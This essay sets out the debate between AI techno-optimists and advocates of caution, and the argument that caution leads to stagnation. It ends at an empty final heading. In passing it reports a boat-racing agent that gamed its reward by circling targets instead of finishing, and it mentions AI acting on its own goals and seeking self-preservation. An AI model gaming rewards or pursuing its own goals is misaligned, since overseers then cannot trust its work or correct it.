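# Techno-optimism and safety-focused caution in AI development, and the argument that caution leads to stagnation

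## Who are the techno-optimists and the advocates of caution, and what do they disagree about?

Techno-optimism is the view that technology does far more good than harm and that people should speed up its development. Safety-focused caution is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) should advance no faster than developers' ability to make it safe, even if this causes delays. The dispute between them took its present form in 2022 and 2023 and concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Techno-optimists argue that caution leads to stagnation, a lasting fall in the rate of technological or economic progress. Advocates of caution answer that optimism makes developers careless with a technology whose failures may be irreversible.

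In this debate, a "pause" means stopping gains in AI capability for a time, and "pacing" means slowing them so that safety work can keep up. The "cost of delay" is the benefit people lose when a technology arrives later than it could have.

The two stances met in a public exchange in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light to check a frightening shape, hoping for a pile of clothes, and finds a real creature. Clark described himself as a "true technology optimist" and also as "deeply afraid." His optimism was largely a forecast that AI would keep advancing, since he had watched its capabilities grow with computing power for a decade and saw no technical obstacle ahead. He was also hopeful, though not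 certain, that developers could align such systems, that is, get them to act as people intend.

Clark gave two main reasons for his fear. The first was a problem that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about in 2016. An AI agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game found that it could collect points by circling through the same targets, crashing and catching fire as it went, and it never finished the race. Clark sees the same problem in today's language models, which developers train on imperfect measures of helpfulness. His second reason was that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors. He urged the public to force companies to release data on employment, mental health and misaligned behavior, but did not call for a pause.

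David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day. He accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said it was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them, to the harm of rivals or the public. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), and Amodei rejected the accusation.

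Sacks's charge was about motive and did not settle whether Clark was right about the technology, since a company can profit from a rule and still describe a real danger. Techno-optimists could also be right about the technology, even though many of them invest in the firms that regulation would restrain.

### What techno-optimists claim

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the best-known statement of the position. Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, begins by arguing that economic growth can come only from population, natural resources and technology. He writes that developed societies are losing population and that resource use has limits, so only technology can sustain growth. He argues that a society that stops growing turns to zero-sum conflict, then decays and finally dies.

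Andreessen also argues that free markets find useful technologies better than officials do, because buyers and sellers have knowledge that no central planner can gather. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. Advocates of caution worry about the harm a technology might do to third parties, which this figure doesn't measure because it covers only how innovators and the public divide the gains.

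Andreessen calls for "accelerationism," by which he means deliberately driving technological development forward so that each advance feeds the next. He regards AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He therefore argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder."

That conclusion holds only if faster AI would prevent the deaths in question and would not cause more deaths than it prevented. Andreessen supports the first premise with a list of past successes, including vaccines, electric light and the Green Revolution in farming. He offers little for the second beyond a general confidence that people will always master their tools. The Manifesto lists existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, as one of several names for a sixty-year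 "demoralization campaign" against technology. The same list includes "tech ethics," "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty about harm is no reason to delay protection. Andreessen denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both counts in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

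Andreessen drew on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little or no restriction. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's leaders.

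In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, set out a theory for the movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. On their reading of work by the physicist Jeremy England, matter that captures free energy and turns it into entropy tends to persist and multiply. They treat life and intelligence as products of this tendency, and companies and states as larger organisms that also compete for resources. They then apply Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, under which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system and cannot steer it with any accuracy.

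This argument has at least two problems. First, a physical tendency, even a real one, gives nobody a reason to promote it. A commenter beneath the notes illustrated this by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Second, the appeal to Fisher's theorem relies on natural selection, which improves a population because some variants fail while others survive. Selection offers no protection against a failure that wipes out everyone at once.

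Jezos and bayeslord also differ from Andreessen about the goal, though all three want faster AI. Andreessen insists that machines serve people. The e/acc notes declare no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists," who expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms as it spreads beyond Earth.

Most techno-optimist writing is less theoretical. In *The death of humanity*, published in *Fortune* in October 2026, Messer (2026) predicted a "magical age" rather than humanity's death. He added that everyone who promotes the darker story has something to sell. Sacks had made a similar allegation against Anthropic a year earlier.

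### What advocates of caution ask for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organized the two most prominent appeals. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023 that has gathered about 31,800 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Failing that, they asked governments to impose a moratorium.

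The letter calls for laboratories and independent experts to use the time gained to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance. Policymakers would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. The signatories also proposed a general standard that developers should build powerful AI only once they have good grounds for confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, with stronger grounds for more consequential systems.

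The signatories said explicitly that they did not want to halt all AI development. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated that research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. But the length of the proposed delay was unclear. The signatories set a minimum of six months and no maximum, and they wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Nobody had worked out what evidence would meet that standard for an AI model. Readers could therefore interpret the letter as proposing a short delay or an indefinite one, depending on whether they were sympathetic or hostile to it.

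The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that such systems can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing them. The statement sets no expiry date and does not specify how to measure scientific consensus or public support.

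Supporters came from well beyond the AI field. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed both the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, as supporters. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and more than 50,000 signatories. The statement's website later showed 71,390 signatories and the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015, probably because the figures date from different days.

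Both appeals express considerable optimism about AI. The 2023 letter ends with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement of the 2025 statement, praises AI tools that could help with pressing problems. The institute objects to a particular class of system, while Andreessen objects to any slowing of AI.

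### The questions underneath the dispute

Separating at least five questions makes it easier to see where techno-optimists and advocates of caution disagree, but much of the public argument treats the two stances as rival answers to a single question. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) gives the usual picture, in which "doomers" fear that dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near and accelerationists expect AGI to solve humanity's problems. AGI is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

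The two sides largely agree about how capable AI will become. Andreessen anticipates an "intelligence takeoff," and Clark expects the technology to go further than almost anyone foresees. The people who signed the 2025 statement want to prohibit superintelligence, so they presumably think it is possible. Views on economic growth are less predictable. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, Clark explained why he was relatively pessimistic about how much growth AI would bring. Clark, an advocate of caution, thus expects very powerful AI but a fairly slow economic response to it.

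They disagree much more sharply about how likely a catastrophe is. Andreessen argues from history that people feared earlier technologies and went on to master them. Clark doubts that experience with ordinary machines is a good guide to AI, because developers train a model, test it afterwards and discover abilities that nobody designed. The historical record counts in Andreessen's favor, since many past alarms were false. But it is weaker evidence about a technology that might act on its own goals, because no earlier technology did.

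A related question is whether people could correct a mistake after making it. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. If he is right, developers should build quickly, see what breaks and repair it. This approach has worked for many products, but it requires that people survive the failure and are still in control. People who see even a small chance of extinction or permanent loss of control will therefore want safeguards beforehand, while people who expect only recoverable failures will regard the same safeguards as waste. So two people could agree on how many accidents AI will cause and still disagree about policy.

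The two sides also disagree about who should decide how AI is developed. Andreessen and the founders of e/acc want the decisions dispersed through markets. The 2023 signatories object to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders," the 2025 statement would require public support, and Clark has said that the rest of the world deserves a vote. Andreessen complains about unelected, unaccountable experts, so each side accuses the other of handing society's future to a small elite. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI when Anthropic has compared it to nuclear weapons, which American law does not let private companies build. Clark answered that AI resembles a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons together, and that society has to work out how to govern the factory. His answer explains why a simple ban would also block useful products,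 but not why Anthropic should be among the owners.

The last question is how to weigh people alive now against people who may live later. Delay most harms people who are ill or poor today. In *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who takes the risks seriously, gives the example of the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which spent 23 years in clinical trials. He attributes six of those years to precautions by the World Health Organization. Extinction, by contrast, would also prevent all later generations from existing. But each camp has reasons to care about both the present and the future. Andreessen looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more, and an extinction within decades would kill billions of people already alive.

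### Positions between the poles

These questions are separate, and people combine the answers differently. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen six weeks after the Manifesto with an essay called *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI was an exception in one respect because it might become a new kind of mind that overtakes humanity. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking claims. In a follow-up in January 2025, he also considered an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Few signatories of the pause letter have suggested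 anything so drastic. The weak point of d/acc is that many technologies can be used for both attack and defense, such as a system that finds software flaws, which helps whichever side uses it first.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to study the history of progress, objects to the choice between optimism and pessimism. In *Why I'm a proud solutionist* (2021), he argued that optimists can become complacent about problems and pessimists can give up on them. His alternative, "solutionism," means admitting that a danger is real and then working to overcome it. This attitude appeals to many people, but those who share it can still disagree about whether to keep training larger models before a solution is found.

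The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a premise that Andreessen and Clark share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades because organizations adopt new methods slowly. They favor resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover, over attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. Rapid gains in AI models since then challenge this view but do not refute its main claim, which is about adoption. In a July 2026 interview for the economics newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41*, the author Sebastian Mallaby drew the same distinction, describing extraordinary progress at the frontier but expecting companies to need considerable time to reorganize around it.

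James Pethokoukis, who writes that newsletter, favors faster growth and thinks superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, but he doesn't accept all the forecasts that often come with that view. He dismissed *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, mainly because of its economics. The scenario has real output growing by 50 percent in 2032 and employment eventually falling to 12 percent, figures he found absurd.

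A final group thinks both camps focus on the wrong problems. The first work cited in the 2023 pause letter is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four promptly criticized the letter. They wanted regulators to deal with harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media, and they thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the people responsible. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have since argued that accelerationists and many advocates of caution belong to overlapping intellectual movements with common origins. Albergotti (2026) makes a milder version of the complaint in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, arguing that fixation on extinction can hide economic and social disruption. The worry is reasonable because attention is limited, but it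 would be decisive only if extinction were very unlikely or if measures against the two kinds of harm competed. Some measures do not compete; for example, the data on jobs and mental health that Clark wants companies to publish would also be useful to these critics.

### What surveys of researchers show

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they formed two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters disagreed about the importance of safety work, but 78 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The least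 concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Familiarity may produce concern, or worried people may read more about the subject. The sample is too small and too far from random to show which explanation is right.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in late 2023, and about 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

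The researchers also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Roughly 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Most of those who wanted a change chose "somewhat" rather than "much" slower or faster. The typical disagreement over speed is therefore one of degree, and the respondents do not look like two opposed blocs. Like Clark, many researchers have both high hopes and serious fears. Field's clusters are compatible with this, since people may disagree about what kind of thing AI is but hold fairly similar views on whether to worry. Both surveys predate the systems of 2026, so opinion may have shifted since.

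Individuals do change their views. Clark began as a skeptical technology journalist and says he came to his present position reluctantly, after being repeatedly surprised by what larger models could do. Hinton, who spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI, had assumed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. When he left Google in 2023, he said he no longer believed this.

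Public debate, however, may be pushing people toward fixed sides. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who favors caution, claimed in *AI #189* in October 2026 that opponents were attacking anyone connected with AI safety in order to polarize the issue. He is a participant in the dispute, and advocates of caution have also questioned their opponents' motives. In the speech that provoked Sacks, Clark had alleged that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a machine.

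## How is caution supposed to lead to stagnation?

The claim that caution causes stagnation is older than the dispute over AI. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, gave a compact version: if governments plan for every hypothetical worst case, many of the best cases will never happen. Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was writing about the internet, commercial drones and 3D printing, and he has since applied the same reasoning to AI. Other writers supplied further parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

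1. Cautious policymakers hold back a new technology until its developers show that it is safe.
2. The public blames regulators for harm it can see and not for benefits that never arrive, so regulators refuse or delay too much.
3. People learn to make a technology safe mainly by using it and correcting their errors, so holding it back also holds back safety.
4. Rules accumulate, and their fixed costs keep out newcomers who would have brought new ideas.
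5. Fear spreads from rules into the wider culture, and worldwide rules would leave no country free to show the others what they are missing.
6. Therefore, caution about AI leads to stagnation.

People who use this argument often confuse three conclusions: that a technology will arrive later, that progress will be slower, and that progress will stop for good. The differences are large. Suppose living standards start at 1 and would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year.

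| Effect of caution | Living standards after 50 years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.38 | None |
| Growth starts two years late | 4.13 | 6 percent |
| Growth falls to 2 percent a year | 2.69 | 39 percent |
| Growth ends after ten years | 1.34 | 69 percent |

A two-year wait is a loss, but it isn't stagnation, because growth then continues at its old rate. A lasting fall in growth to 2 percent is stagnation, though a later government could reverse it. Stagnation is permanent only if nobody can restore growth even after people recognize the mistake.

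### What the precautionary principle requires

How far caution holds back new technology depends on which version of the precautionary principle policymakers follow. Under the weak version, which governments agreed to at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. San Francisco adopted similar wording in 2003. The strong version puts the burden of proof on innovators, who must show that a technology is safe before they may use it. Thierer defines the principle in this strong sense and proposes the opposite default, permissionless innovation, under which people may try new things until someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

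Advocates of caution about AI have asked for both kinds of measures. Clark's request for more data from companies fits the weak version and would delay very little. The pause letter's general standard for building powerful systems is much closer to the strong version. An argument against the strong version is therefore not automatically an argument against audits or disclosure.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that almost every policy, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm. A government that forbids nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. If officials applied the strong principle consistently, they would have to forbid nuclear plants, coal plants and the electricity shortage that would result without them. Sunstein concluded that the principle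 seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

This objection counts against both camps. Advocates of caution can't justify a pause just by pointing to a possible catastrophe, because a pause might also cause deaths. But Andreessen makes the same mistake Sunstein criticized when he calls slowing AI a form of murder, since he treats one possible harm as decisive and ignores the other. Sunstein himself kept a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, which would let governments guard against the worst outcome if they also counted the costs of doing so.

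In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky make the related complaint that people who invoke the San Francisco ordinance assume a regulation will do more for health than the alternative, when they ought to prove it. This is a fair criticism of how some campaigners use the principle, but it is less fair to the ordinance, whose wording lets officials compare the costs and benefits of acting.

Sunstein's point doesn't settle what a government should do when it can't estimate the risks on either side. Thierer thinks it should allow the technology, because people usually adapt to new tools and can deal with problems as they appear. His confidence in that default depends on the claims about regulators, learning and rules in the rest of the argument.

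### Harms that people see and benefits they miss

In 1850 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat distinguished between the effects of a policy that people see and those they don't. Thierer illustrates the distinction with the early internet, which US authorities kept closed to commerce until around 1990. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal." Thierer thinks the officials meant well but couldn't imagine the search engines and online shops they were delaying.

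Milton and Rose Friedman applied the idea to regulators' incentives in *Free to Choose* (1980), using the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. If an FDA official approves a drug that kills people, reporters and politicians will hold her responsible. If she rejects a drug that would have saved just as many, she will hear little about it, since the patients who die don't know that the drug would have helped them. Even a conscientious official will learn to fear approving a harmful drug more than rejecting a useful one.

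A made-up example shows how this can lead to more deaths. An agency reviews 100 drugs, of which 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous. Each safe drug would save 20 lives in its first year, and each dangerous drug would kill 50 people before doctors noticed and stopped prescribing it. A lenient agency approves all the safe drugs and, by mistake, 4 of the dangerous ones. These drugs save 1,800 people and kill 200, a net gain of 1,600 lives. A strict agency approves no dangerous drugs but wrongly rejects 30 safe ones, so the drugs it approves save 1,200 people. The strict agency's errors lead to 600 deaths and the lenient agency's to 200, but the public can identify only the lenient agency's victims.

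The answer changes if one error can be much worse than the others. Suppose one of the 4 dangerous drugs kills 1,000 people instead of 50. The lenient agency's net gain then falls to 650 lives, and the strict agency does better. So the case for leniency depends on the size of the worst error as well as on how often errors happen, and the two sides disagree about how bad the worst error could be with AI.

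Regulators can also err towards refusal without intending to. Wildavsky and Wildavsky describe an imaginary person whom regulators use to set limits on factory emissions. He lives within 200 meters of the plant for 70 years, stays outdoors day and night, and develops cancer as readily as rodents bred to be susceptible to it. Each assumption may look prudent, but the overestimates multiply. If three such assumptions each overstate the risk tenfold, the final estimate is a thousand times too high.

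Companies have lopsided incentives too. A company earns money from the products it launches and usually earns nothing from those it holds back, so its managers have reason to err towards release. An overcautious regulator may partly offset this. The public also sometimes learns about missing benefits. AIDS activists protested at the FDA in 1988 because they knew that experimental drugs existed, and the agency later created a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. Many AI users would similarly notice if a government withdrew their chatbot, although nobody would notice that a cure went undiscovered because a model was delayed.

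By itself, this mechanism implies only that a technology will arrive later. Online commerce grew quickly once the authorities permitted it. Thierer also complained that the FDA had ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its $99 genetic test, but the agency authorized some of the company's tests from 2015 onwards. Growth slows for longer only if officials delay each new generation of a technology, not just the first. Thierer could reasonably answer that such examples understate the damage, because a product that regulators stop for good leaves little evidence behind. This makes the size of the effect hard to measure, as studies of other industries confirm.

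### Learning from error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a bolder claim, that taking risks makes people safer. He set out an early version in a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) argued that the first models of a machine are rarely reliable and that engineers improve them by seeing what goes wrong. If a government demands a guarantee against error before the first trial, engineers will never build a second generation that benefits from the lessons. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would have failed this test. Developers could rarely give such a guarantee, because they would have to rule out an endless series of hypothetical harms.

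Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), turned this into a general theory with two strategies: anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, and resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering from it. To anticipate well, officials must know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. A resilient society needs less foresight, but it needs plenty of wealth, knowledge and organization that it can apply to problems nobody predicted. According to the sociologist James Short's review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change and also know what to do about it. If they have only one of these, he preferred resilience.

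Wildavsky gave three reasons for this preference. First, nobody can be certain of an action's effects in advance. Second, the same objects produce both safety and harm, so banning them removes both. Third, under what he called the "rule of sacrifice," a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some fail, much as an economy adapts when weak firms close.

Wildavsky (1980) also linked safety to growth, observing in *Richer is Safer* that from 1870 to 1970 rising wealth and industrialization accompanied greater safety from accidents and disease, except possibly at the highest levels. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate by the legal scholar Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. By this reasoning, an expensive safety rule can kill people by making them poorer.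 The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* uses Wildavsky's work to argue that, at a minimum, a regulation must save more people than it kills.

The learning argument supports the claim that caution slows progress, because each trial improves the next. If every trial removes a tenth of a machine's remaining faults, ten trials leave about 35 percent of them and five trials leave 59 percent. Halving the number of trials therefore produces a more dangerous machine as well as fewer machines. This is Wildavsky's most important contribution to the stagnation argument, because on his account too much caution reduces safety as well as progress.

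Short accepted much of this but thought Wildavsky had gone too far. Wildavsky reasoned that if society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the new technologies must do more good than harm. Short pointed out that many of these hazards already existed and that scientists discovered them through careful monitoring. Much of the improvement in public health also came from governments that took on the anticipatory role Wildavsky distrusted. The link between wealth and safety is real, but it may depend partly on regulation.

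Short's second criticism is that companies, governments and unions often hide mistakes to avoid short-term costs, so others can't learn from them. The people harmed may also receive little of the benefit. Both problems suggest that trial and error works best alongside rules that make companies report failures. Such rules would help people learn more from each trial, so Wildavsky's reasoning gives techno-optimists no grounds for opposing them.

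### Errors that nobody survives

Trial and error works only if someone is left to learn from the error, as Wildavsky accepted. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when a small error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people must anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover." Thierer likewise notes that American law has sometimes set aside the presumption in favor of innovation where a technology threatened catastrophic harm to health or the environment, though he calls such cases extremely rare. The founders of this argument and the advocates of caution therefore agree on the principle but disagree about whether frontier AI is one of the exceptions.

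The rule of sacrifice has a similar limit. Backups and competition protect a system only if its parts fail independently, and Short stresses that the parts of large, closely connected systems often don't. This matters for AI because thousands of organizations may rely on copies of the same model. If one bank's software fails, other banks can take its customers and learn from its mistake, but a flaw in a model they all use could affect every bank at once.

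The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the precautionary tradition an argument based on irreversible harm. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology gives people power over the whole planet and the distant future, while their ability to foresee the results lags behind. He thought that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of happiness. In his view, a person may gamble with her own life or fortune, but not with the existence of future generations for an improvement that humanity could live without. He would permit that gamble only to avert a supreme evil.

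Techno-optimists have two replies. The first is that Jonas sets no limit on which imagined dangers count. People can imagine almost any technology leading to disaster, and if every such possibility counted, they could build nothing. Wildavsky had already made a version of this objection, arguing that people who count endless future generations give them infinite value and so penalize the living. An advocate of caution can respond by requiring evidence that a danger is more than conceivable. For AI, that evidence includes the fears many researchers expressed in the 2023 survey. These are opinions, not measurements, but few technologies have worried so many of the people developing them.

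Andreessen's warning about societies that stop growing suggests the other reply, that stagnation is itself bad enough to justify a gamble. But Jonas's exception applies only if the loss would be comparable to extinction. A society can recover from getting AI ten years late or growing more slowly for a generation. Only permanent stagnation comes close to extinction, so the optimists' argument needs its last and most speculative step.

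Wildavsky's theory also does not cover dangers that are both unpredictable and irreversible. Anticipating the dangers of a superintelligence requires knowledge that nobody has yet, and resilience requires that people survive and remain in control. Advocates of a pause want to use the extra time to gain the missing knowledge. Optimists answer that engineers can gain it only by building, and Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses." Which side is right depends mainly on how much researchers can learn about a dangerous system from a weaker and safer one. If the lessons carry over, developers can proceed in small steps and correct their errors as they go, but if new abilities appear suddenly, as Clark says they sometimes do, developers may learn too little from the earlier steps.

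### How rules accumulate

A single rule rarely stops an industry, and critics of regulation worry more about the accumulation of rules. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that in a stable society, more and more groups organize to protect their own interests, and the arrangements they win make the economy slower to adopt new methods. Wildavsky saw the same danger in laws that require separate studies of each project's effect on health, employment, cities and so on. Short quotes his warning that public policy could become "all constants and no variables," with everyone protected and nobody left to bear the burden of change.

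Rules that each cause a short delay can together slow progress. Suppose a firm needs two years to develop each generation of a product, and each new rule adds two months to that time. With six new rules, each generation takes three years, so over twelve years the firm completes four generations instead of six.

The costs also fall unevenly. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a startup with $4 million in revenue must spend half its revenue on it, while a company with $4 billion spends 0.05 percent. Wildavsky predicted in 1979 that guarding against every conceivable risk would make small organizations less able to compete and so reduce innovation. He added that this could make society less safe, since a few large organizations tend to respond to a surprise in the same way and may all be wrong. Thierer's objection to "Mother, May I" regulation starts from the same concern about whether small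 firms can enter a market. The internet let amateurs and small firms try out ideas without asking permission, and he wants the rest of the economy to work the same way.

Sacks's accusation against Anthropic also has a serious economic point behind it, since a large AI company can afford to comply with rules that its smaller rivals can't. But the effect depends on how lawmakers write the rule. They can exempt small developers or apply it only to the largest training runs, as the pause letter proposed. Very few startups could afford such a run anyway. The cost of computing power probably keeps more newcomers out of frontier AI than the cost of compliance does. The argument is stronger against rules on ordinary uses of AI in medicine, lending or hiring, where many small firms could otherwise take part.

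Optimists usually propose that courts award compensation after a harm, instead of requiring permission beforehand. Wildavsky admired older American tort law, the law of personal injury, because it punished only careless companies. He complained that by the 1980s judges had largely replaced negligence with strict liability, under which a company may have to pay even if it took reasonable care. He thought companies responded by withholding useful products and doctors by ordering unnecessary tests. Short replied that the older law had often been callous to victims and that lawsuits had done little to deter injuries that appear only years later. Lawsuits would also be useless after a catastrophe that left no plaintiffs or courts.

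Accumulating rules could therefore cause stagnation, meaning a lasting fall in the rate of progress. The fall need not be permanent, because governments sometimes repeal rules. For example, the United States abolished most federal control of airline fares and routes from 1978 onwards.

### From rules to culture

Some writers think the deeper problem is that people stop wanting progress. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the journalist Virginia Postrel described a conflict between "dynamism" and "stasis." Dynamists expect progress to come from many uncoordinated experiments whose mistakes people can correct. Postrel divided their opponents into reactionaries, who want to restore the past, and technocrats, who want to manage change according to a plan. She argued that both groups use fear of disorder to win support for control. Thierer calls both groups "technocrats" and treats the precautionary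 principle as their main tool.

Postrel's distinction is useful, but it describes attitudes and doesn't show that one side's fears are false. It also fits the AI dispute badly, because Clark and Buterin welcome decentralized invention in most fields but want controls on AI. A person can be a dynamist about medicine, housing and energy and still think we need a plan for machines that can act on their own goals.

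In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, quantified the cultural argument using energy use per person in the United States, which rose for a long time before leveling off in the 1970s. He argued that flying cars and cheap nuclear power failed to arrive largely because of this change. He blamed regulation, lawsuits and a hostility to energy use that he called "ergophobia." Environmental regulation did expand in the 1970s, which fits his account. But oil prices also rose steeply that decade, and engineers found ways to do the same work with less energy, so the leveling off doesn't show how much culture contributed.

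Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, reached a similar diagnosis in his 2011 essay *The End of the Future*. He noted that travel had become faster for centuries until airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003. He also wrote that environmentalism and fears of nuclear proliferation had defeated the nuclear industry, and that computing was almost the only field still moving quickly. But he didn't blame only overcautious regulators. He acknowledged that the state had pushed science forward in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, and he complained that later politicians neither understood engineering nor would move money into it. On this account, stagnation comes partly from a lack of public ambition, which deregulation alone wouldn't fix.

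With AI, the cultural argument is usually a complaint about alarming language. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) collected warnings of human extinction from newspapers and activists and argued that such rhetoric pushes policymakers towards rules that would discourage useful innovation. They grant that AI systems can pose real threats and that many critics raise their concerns calmly. Their quotations show that the language has become more dramatic, but not that it causes bad laws. Showing that would require comparing what legislators did with what they would have done after a calmer debate. The psychology they invoke can also lead to too little caution, since an attractive product can make people too confident as easily as a frightening story can make them too worried.

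If culture does change in this way, it would slow progress for longer than a particular rule would, because voters who fear technology will keep electing people who restrict it. Still, attitudes can recover. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Thiel said that whether stagnation ends is not automatic but depends on what people do.

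### Could stagnation become permanent?

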